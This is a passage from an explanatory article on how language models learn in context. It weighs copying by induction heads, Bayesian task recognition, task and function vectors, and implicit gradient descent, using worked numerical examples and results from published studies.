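The vote also can't produce an answer that none of the demonstrations contains. After "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", the answer to "Egypt" should be "Cairo", and copying a label could only give the wrong capital. Şahin and colleagues compared their two models on 34 tasks that require answers of this kind, with five demonstrations each. In some tasks, a demonstration could happen to have the same answer as the query, so they also ran a version that excluded such demonstrations:

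| Accuracy | Normal training | Training that suppressed copying |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, query's answer excluded from the demonstrations | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Weakening the ability to copy hardly changed the overall average score, and it improved scores when none of the demonstrated answers was right for the query. In-context learning can therefore develop without strong induction heads, at least in a model with 1 billion weights and fairly low scores. But scores dropped a lot on the sentence-level tasks, where the normally trained model did well only if the right answer could appear among the demonstrations. Copying seems to matter most for tasks like the one in the sentiment prompt, where the possible answers are already in the text.

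## Identifying a task the model already knows

A prompt might list "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" and end with "Egypt:". The model can't copy "Cairo" from the examples, but if it learned the capitals in training, it only needs to work out that the task is to name a country's capital. On this view, the examples select a task the model already knows, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

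According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to describe this selection as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises this pattern can better predict what comes next. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property behind such a pattern a concept. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model can infer the same concept and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

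Let *D* be the demonstrations, *x* the query and *θ* a possible task. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid D, x) \propto P(\theta)\,P(D, x \mid \theta)$$

The prior, *P*(*θ*), is how probable the task was before the model read the prompt, which depends on how common it was in training. The likelihood, *P*(*D*, *x* | *θ*), is how probable the prompt would be if that were the task. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to one, is the posterior. The model's prediction is an average over the tasks, weighted by the posterior:

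$$P(y \mid D, x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid D, x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D, x)$$

### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned two ways to label film reviews, and gives normal labelling a prior of 0.9 and flipped labelling a prior of 0.1. To allow for mistakes, each label follows the rule in use with probability 0.8. The label "Positive" on a negative review then has a probability of 0.8 under flipped labelling and 0.2 under normal labelling, so it multiplies the odds of flipped labelling by 4, while a correctly labelled review divides those odds by 4.

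| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of flipped labelling | Probability of flipped labelling | Probability of "Positive" for "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The last column gives a weighted average of the two rules' predictions. With no demonstrations, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Two flipped demonstrations are enough to reverse the answer.

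If half of the demonstrations are flipped, the factors of 4 and 1/4 cancel and the prior stays at 0.9 to 0.1. This could explain why random labels often do little harm. The labels give no evidence about whether to flip, but the reviews and the words "Positive" and "Negative" still show that the task is sentiment analysis rather than, say, sorting reviews by genre.

But with 16 demonstrations and two labels, random labels split exactly in half in only about 20% of prompts. In another 40%, flipped labels outnumber correct ones by at least two, which would reverse the answer in this example. The small losses that Min and colleagues found therefore require a much stronger prior for normal labelling. If that prior is 0.999, at least 11 of the 16 labels must be flipped to reverse the answer, which happens in about 10.5% of prompts. The model might also assign some probability to a third possibility,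 that the labels are pure noise. Random labels would then make it less confident without changing its answer, much as Kossen and colleagues observed.

The lasting gap that Kossen and colleagues found between correct and flipped labels is harder to explain. Enough flipped demonstrations should close the gap unless the model gives flipped labelling a prior probability of exactly zero. Real models often follow flipped labels, which a model with that prior would never do.

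### Xie and colleagues' theory and experiments

A prompt is an odd text by the standards of the training data. In a biography, "German" may lead to "physicist", but it hardly ever leads to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still find the right concept as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that each demonstration contains enough evidence to outweigh these unnatural jumps. For the correct concept *θ*\* and every other concept *θ*, the condition is

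$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here *k* is the length of a demonstration in tokens, $KL_j$ measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for the *j*-th token, and the terms on the right bound the error from the start of each demonstration and the separator before it. Longer demonstrations add more terms to the left side, so the inputs also help identify the concept, even if the labels are unreliable.

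The proof assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly, that the prompt's concept occurred in training, and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, in which every token depends on a hidden state that changes from one token to the next. Later accounts relax some of these assumptions.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language with five concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. Both became more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the transformers had trained on only one concept, or on text with random transitions between tokens. It also failed when prompts came from concepts missing from the training data.

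We would expect that last failure if demonstrations only select among known tasks. But Kossen and colleagues' models learned to tell apart the writers of private messages. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the models selected the general task of identifying an author and inferred the details from the prompt, but this makes the line between selecting a task and learning one much less clear.

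### Order and consistency

If the demonstrations are independent of one another once the task is known, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each demonstration:

$$P(D \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i, y_i \mid \theta)$$

A product is the same in any order, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the posterior. Real models are sensitive to order, though, and the ones Kossen and colleagues tested favoured the later of two conflicting mappings.

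This is stronger evidence against the simple version of the theory than against Xie and colleagues' version. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the text before it, so even a perfect Bayesian answer can change with the order. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed their own transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this variation was probably due to imperfect learning, since a transformer of that size reached only 60% accuracy even with 64 of the longest demonstrations.

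A more direct test comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They considered data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A Bayesian predictor that treats the data this way must have the martingale property:

$$P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

The prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one. Generating the observations in between must not change the prediction on average, because they contain no new evidence.

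For example, a standard Bayesian rule estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After two heads in eight flips, the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. Suppose the predictor generates a ninth flip itself. If the flip is heads, which happens with probability 0.3, the estimate rises to 4/11. If it is tails, the estimate falls to 3/11. The average estimate is still 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3. If a model's average estimate drifted to 0.4, its prediction would have changed without any new information about the coin.

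Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin flips to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, had the models generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, they fell outside it more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an invented medical task that described symptoms and diagnoses in words.

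Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt included more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian predictor. GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it exactly.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results are good evidence against exact Bayesian inference on data of this kind, but the failures on long sequences are weaker evidence because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip will do so in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. It may also be reasonable for a language model to predict that patterns in text will change. Its predictions should then depend on order, and the martingale property would not apply.

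### Models that are approximately Bayesian

Whether a model counts as Bayesian also depends on which prior researchers compare it with. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers trained on mixtures of artificial tasks with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the tasks that occurred in training, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers every task that could have occurred.

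One of their settings involves drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt now shows 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.80 probability of being red. The generalizing predictor, unlike the memorizing one, can learn about urns that weren't in training. It uses the same rule as in the coin example and gives (60 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 0.60.

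The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when they had trained on few tasks, and like the generalizing one when they had trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalized and then drifted towards memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues described this with a weighted average of the two predictors, *M* and *G*:

$$\text{prediction} = w\,M + (1 - w)\,G$$

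The weight *w* reflects a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. Early in training, the transformers' bias toward simple solutions favours the generalizing predictor. As evidence accumulates, the memorizing predictor's better fit counts for more. With three fitted parameters, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. On linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

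Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and diminishing returns from additional training data. This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' results, because a model can approximate a Bayesian predictor on average and still fail a strict consistency test.

But the formula isn't fully Bayesian, because *w* depends only on training and stays fixed while the model reads the prompt. In the urn example, 60 red balls in 100 fit neither known urn well, and a full Bayesian update would multiply the odds in favour of the generalizing predictor by more than 8,000. The main analysis would not reveal this problem, because it used only sequences from tasks that the transformers had trained on. For a real language model, nobody can list the training tasks or their priors.

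Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied which priors work best by splitting a model's error into failure to identify the task from the prompt and failure to learn well enough from limited training data. A heavy-tailed prior gives unusual tasks more probability. Their theory predicts that this makes an unusual task easier to identify but makes learning from the training data harder, especially when data is scarce. Experiments on numerical tasks, such as predicting a randomly fluctuating quantity, supported both predictions. Adding rare tasks to the training data may therefore help or harm in-context learning, depending on how much data there is.

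### Nonsense labels and the set of possible answers

Liu argues that the results with mixed nonsense labels contradict Xie and colleagues. Liu reasons that these labels match no coherent concept, so under their account the posterior should stay spread over many concepts and sensible answers such as "dog" should become likely again, but "dog" had a probability of less than 0.2%.

But a Bayesian could infer which answers are allowed without inferring what they mean. Suppose there are two possibilities: each label can be any of 10,000 words, or all the labels come from the same randomly chosen set of five. Liu's prompts had eight labels drawn from five words. The probability of such a sequence is 10⁻³² under the first possibility and about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ under the second, where repeated words are much more likely. Seeing the labels multiplies the odds of the second possibility by about 300 million,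 and under that possibility "dog" is not an allowed answer. Liu accepts a similar argument for identical labels, calling them strong Bayesian evidence for a task with only one answer.

The low probability of "dog" is also less striking compared with the zero-shot baseline. In Liu's four-animal version of the task, three models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% without any demonstrations. A model that completely ignored the nonsense labels might not give "dog" a higher probability than that.

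Liu also argues that one model was not doing Bayesian inference, because it computed the right answer in its middle layers and then replaced it. But Bayes' rule describes how the answer should depend on the prompt, not how a network computes it. The middle layers might represent what the animal is, and the later layers might combine this with evidence about which answers are allowed.

The results rule out a narrow theory in which the model can identify only tasks with meaningful labels. They also show how hard the broader theory is to test, because with enough possible tasks and a suitable prior, it can fit almost any result. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying the prior and likelihood before they look at the model's answers.

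### Extracting a task from the model

If demonstrations select a task, the model should represent that task somewhere in its activations. Two groups found such representations in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted them from prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer should be "Yellow":

1. Replace the query with an unrelated one, such as "Plum", so that the representation can't contain the answer for "Corn".
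2. Run the model and save its state at the final arrow after a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations.
4. Replace the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

The experiments used 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, including translation, antonyms and capitals, and models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. The procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. Without the vector or demonstrations, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The procedure always worked best at an intermediate layer.

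Hendel and colleagues then inserted the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another:

| Demonstrated task | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, without the vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

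The model mostly performed the inserted vector's task, although it could still attend to the demonstrations of the other task. The vectors also contained recognisable information. When Hendel and colleagues converted the French-to-English translation vector to token probabilities, "English" was among the top ten tokens, even though the word hadn't appeared in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from individual attention heads:

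1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they selected 10 of 448.
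5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector.

In symbols, the function vector for task *t* is

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t$$

where *A* is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the average output of head *h* on that task. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the state at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks:

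| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled, with the vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector restored somewhat more than half of those correct answers. Adding the average of the whole state instead of the selected heads' outputs gave only 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered.

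The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When given 'The word "x", means', with a word in place of "x", GPT-J produced the opposite of that word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a task rather than performing it. Adding a fixed vector *v* can't by itself turn words into their antonyms. If it turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold", adding it again should turn "cold" back into "hot", which would require 2*v* = 0, so *v* would have to be zero. The later layers must therefore compute the antonym, and the vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it too late for them to do so. This is how a model could answer "Cairo" after seeing only Athens and Beijing, by identifying the task from the demonstrations and drawing on its weights for the capital.

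### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The selected heads mostly attend to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads do. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and function-vector heads separately to see which contribute more, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens, and function-vector heads by the method of Todd and colleagues.

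The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. An experiment that disables induction heads may therefore also disable heads that carry function vectors.

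To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, and then did the reverse. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and gave the models ten demonstrations from each of 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it considerably, especially in larger models. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

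The results differed for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. In models with at least 345 million weights, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the disagreement about induction heads may therefore arise because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

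Crosbie and Shutova found that induction heads mattered for using demonstrations too, but they didn't exclude heads with high function-vector scores. They also used different tasks from Yin and Steinhardt, many of whose tasks came from Todd and colleagues. The main examples in that earlier work include antonyms and capitals, where copying is less useful than in classification.

The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers but selected induction heads only for their attention pattern. Although they tested the heads on different tasks from those used to select them, heads that help with one set of tasks are likely to help with similar ones. Some function-vector heads may also copy in a more abstract way, like the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found.

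The two kinds of heads are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none later became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the more complex one. Accuracy with demonstrations began to rise around the time induction heads appeared and continued to improve afterwards, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

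*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the comparison on three models with up to 3 billion weights. One was a standard transformer, another started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating layers, and the third applied the same block of layers twice. The results for all three agreed with Yin and Steinhardt's on both measures.

The study also measured how the effect of disabling heads changed over 4,096 tokens of ordinary text. When the researchers disabled 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Losing induction heads eventually did more harm than losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard one. Induction heads may matter more at later positions because there are more earlier passages to copy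 from. The test didn't include long prompts made up of demonstrations, so the result might not hold for them.

### Function vectors and Bayesian inference

Function vectors are good evidence that models form a compact representation of the demonstrated task, but they don't show that models arrive at this representation by Bayesian inference, which would require weighing the evidence in a particular way. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. A learning algorithm that fits a rule to the demonstrations could also store its result in a vector. Hendel and colleagues describe their vector as the output of such an algorithm and leave open how the model computes it.

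The extraction methods also hide how a model handles uncertainty. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, using only those where the model ranked the correct answer first. The resulting vector represents a task the model has clearly identified, but the most distinctive predictions of Bayesian inference are about cases where the evidence is mixed.

Prompts that mix correct and flipped labels could help distinguish Bayesian inference from simple averaging. Suppose one prompt has flipped labels in three of its four demonstrations, and another has them in 30 of 40. If the model simply averages its demonstrations, the vector should be about the same for both prompts, because the share of flipped labels is the same. But in the worked example, a Bayesian would give flipped labelling a probability of 0.64 after the shorter prompt and almost 1 after the longer one, because the flipped labels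 outnumber the correct ones by 2 in the shorter prompt and by 20 in the longer one.

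## Implicit gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A function called the loss measures the network's error on a set of examples, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Several research groups have proposed that a transformer does something similar as it reads the demonstrations in its prompt. In this account, the transformer's weights stay fixed, but its activations act like a small model that the demonstrations train.

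This proposal combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a researcher can choose a transformer's weights so that it performs gradient descent on its demonstrations. The second is that small transformers learn to do this when trained on regression problems. The third, and strongest, is that pretrained language models do it when they read text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that hand-built and specially trained transformers show only what the architecture can do, not what language models do.

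### One step of gradient descent as attention

Linear regression is the simplest case. A linear model predicts *w* · *x* for an input *x*, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the demonstrations:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient of this loss is the sum of each error multiplied by its input. If the weights start at zero, every prediction is zero, so one step with learning rate *η* gives

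$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i$$

and the prediction for the query *x* is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each label counts in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query, which is a simple measure of similarity.

An attention head can compute the same sum. It derives a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each earlier position, and compares the keys with a vector *q* from the current position. Linear attention leaves out the softmax that normally turns these comparisons into weights, and returns

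$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

With the labels as values, the inputs as keys, and *ηx* as *q*, this is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

Suppose the demonstrations have inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, the learning rate is 0.1, and the query is 3. After one step of gradient descent, the prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. Least squares, which finds the weights with the lowest squared error, recovers the rule that each label is twice its input and gives 6, double the prediction after one step.

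If "Positive" is 1 and "Negative" is −1, the sum also has the same form as the weighted vote that describes copying by similarity, although the sum's weights can be negative. An experimenter who sees only the answers therefore can't distinguish a single step of gradient descent from this kind of copying. Further steps differ from copying because they correct the errors left by earlier steps.

### Building a transformer that takes several steps

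Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights that make one linear attention layer take exactly one step. Each position holds an input together with its label. The layer computes a prediction for every demonstration as well as for the query, and subtracts each demonstration's prediction from its label. The next layer treats the remaining errors as its labels, so a stack of layers takes one step per layer. In the example above, this gives:

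| Layers | Remaining errors on the two demonstrations | Added to the query's prediction | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

A learning rate of 0.2 would have reached 6 after one layer, while a rate above 0.4 would have made the errors grow. The best rate depends on the inputs, but training sets the transformer's rate.

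In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for standard transformers, which have softmax attention and feed-forward networks. Their construction uses several layers to perform one gradient descent step on one demonstration. They also showed how a transformer could update the exact solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The architecture can therefore run more than one learning algorithm, and we can't tell from a construction alone which one training will produce.

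In a normal prompt, a label comes after its input rather than sharing a position with it. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an extra attention layer can combine the two in one position, much as the first head in an induction circuit records the previous token. When they trained a two-layer transformer on inputs and labels in separate positions, its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two, apparently because the first layer had learned to merge each input with its label.

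Shen and colleagues consider the constructed weights unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, and the real model has far fewer entries close to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues weaken this objection by noting that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices can be less sparse. Shen and colleagues also raise a better objection, that the construction divides the learning rate by the number of demonstrations without explaining how a model with fixed weights would do this for prompts of different lengths.

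### What small transformers learn from regression

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten demonstrations and inputs of ten numbers. On 10,000 validation problems, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, weights halfway between the trained weights and the constructed weights worked equally well. When the layer and gradient descent were given larger inputs than in training, their errors grew together.

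This agreement is less surprising because a single linear layer can't do much else. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no such layer can do better on average than one step of gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reaches a slightly different form of the result. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, the best solution is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which scales the step differently in different directions.

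Deeper models did better than ordinary gradient descent with as many steps as the models had layers. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues had to modify gradient descent so that each step also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which helps the errors fall more evenly. For a five-layer model, they fitted a learning rate and a shrinkage amount for each layer. This version matched the model more closely than ordinary gradient descent did, but the match was worse for models with softmax attention, which language models use.

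In transformers trained to fit sine waves, which no linear model can fit, a feed-forward network turned each input into a new representation. The attention layer then behaved as if it took a gradient step on a linear model applied to that representation. Film reviews would need a similar conversion before their dot products were useful.

Akyürek and colleagues found a different result in standard transformers. They trained models of various sizes on regression problems with inputs of eight numbers, and compared their predictions with those of several known methods:

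| Number of layers | Method that best matched the predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, but not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Their main model, which had 16 layers, closely matched least squares but was a much poorer match for one step of gradient descent. In the worked example, a model like this should answer close to 6, not 3. When the labels contained random noise, the model's predictions matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian updating prescribes, so the Bayesian account explains these results too.

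A match with least squares doesn't rule out gradient descent, because enough small steps from zero weights lead to the same solution. To look for the method, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to read intermediate quantities from the model's activations. They could recover the sum of each label times its input from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. The sum, which is 10 in the worked example, appears in the one-step formula, but ridge regression and least squares also use it, so its presence doesn't identify the algorithm. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had compared transformers trained on regression with baselines that included an estimate based on the same sum and least squares, the optimal method for that problem.

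Later work on classification suggests that small transformers learn whatever calculation works on their training problems. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer models to tell two groups of random points apart. In one task, both groups were centred on zero and differed only in their spread. The one-step formula applied to the raw inputs would do no better than guessing, because points in both groups are equally likely to fall on either side of zero. The transformer scored 83.0%, close to the 84.0% scored by an ideal classifier that knew the true spreads. In another task, where the groups had different centres, the transformer scored 78.3% and the ideal classifier scored 84.6%.

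### Testing the account on pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to pretrained language models. They left out the softmax and separated the attention to the demonstrations from the attention to the query's own text. The part from the demonstrations is

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \left(\sum_i v_i\, k_i^{\top}\right) q = \Delta W\, q$$

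Attending to the demonstrations therefore has the same effect as adding Δ*W* to a weight matrix. Gradient descent also changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of such products, each of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues concluded that the values act as "meta-gradients" and that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning (further training) on the demonstrations.

The algebra doesn't establish this. In the regression example, the values are labels or remaining errors, so adding them up this way reduces the squared error. In a language model, the values are whatever the head extracts from the text, and the equation holds even if they have nothing to do with errors or any loss.

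Dai and colleagues also compared demonstrations with actual fine-tuning, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six classification datasets. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce the keys and values, with one step per demonstration, in the same order as in the prompt. Of the zero-shot errors that fine-tuning corrected, demonstrations also corrected 85.6% in the smaller model and 89.4% in the larger one.

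Much of this overlap would occur without a shared mechanism, because the models did well with demonstrations in general, averaging 75.5% and 76.5% accuracy. On SST-2, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all queries correctly with demonstrations, but only 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning was also much less accurate, averaging 64.2% for the smaller model.

In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues compared how demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the outputs of the attention layers. They measured the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes.

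*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a common length before subtracting the zero-shot output, so part of the zero-shot output remains in both differences and makes them look alike. With this rescaling, two random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough. Without it, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

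Untrained transformers, which cannot learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones. Across five datasets, the average similarity was 0.09 for both. On Deutch and colleagues' corrected measure of how attention weights change, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, so their claim that untrained models matched or exceeded trained ones is true only for the attention outputs.

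They also point out that fine-tuning adjusts every layer according to the error at the end of the network, whereas demonstrations can affect a layer only through the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns from its own intermediate prediction. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

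Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning with those it gave when it had the same examples in its prompt. They looked at the ten most probable next tokens in each case. On a news classification task with four examples, these lists had less in common than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples:

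| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, the model reached similar accuracy with far fewer examples in its prompt. They suggest task recognition may explain the difference.

These results are good evidence that demonstrations don't act like ordinary fine-tuning of the whole language model. They are weaker evidence about the process that von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues describe, which is gradient descent on a small model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning a single matrix in a middle or late layer, and the outputs still differed. But they couldn't test every part of the network that might contain such a model. They also acknowledge that a weaker version of the hypothesis,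 limited to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations, might be true.

### Order as a test

A full-batch step, as in the derivation above, sums the contributions of all the demonstrations, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues argue that language models can't be doing full-batch gradient descent, because they are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

Gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, in which case their order matters. Suppose two demonstrations both have the input 1, with labels 2 and 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Starting from zero, the weight moves halfway to each label in turn. With 2 first, it goes to 1 and then to 0.5. With 0 first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 1. The final weight is 0.5 times the last label plus 0.25 times the earlier one, so the last label has more influence, which resembles the recency bias in GPT-3. A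 full-batch step gives 1 in either order.

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. Order had a much larger effect on the prompted model than on models they had fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, which can update on a few examples at a time, or with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

However, this comparison depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the two orders in the example end at 0.0198 and 0.02, which are nearly the same. Order should therefore have little effect on fine-tuning with small steps, and the result doesn't rule out an implicit algorithm that takes larger steps.

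A transformer built for full-batch steps can still be sensitive to order if each position can draw only on earlier text, as in a GPT-style model. Von Oswald and colleagues instead let every demonstration draw on all the others. With the same two demonstrations, a query of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the GPT-style model's prediction after one layer is 1 in either order. But the model computes the earlier demonstration's remaining error without using the later one, so the errors passed to the next layer depend on the order. After two layers, the prediction is 1 if the label 2 comes first and 1.5 if it comes last. Order sensitivity is therefore strong evidence against an exact full-batch algorithm, but not against every algorithm that resembles gradient descent.

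Training may also determine how much the order of examples matters. Chaudhry and Gadkari trained their models on examples that were always in random order, and removing all position information lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 78.2% on the task with different centres. Language models, by contrast, train on text, where order usually affects meaning.

### Context as a change of weights

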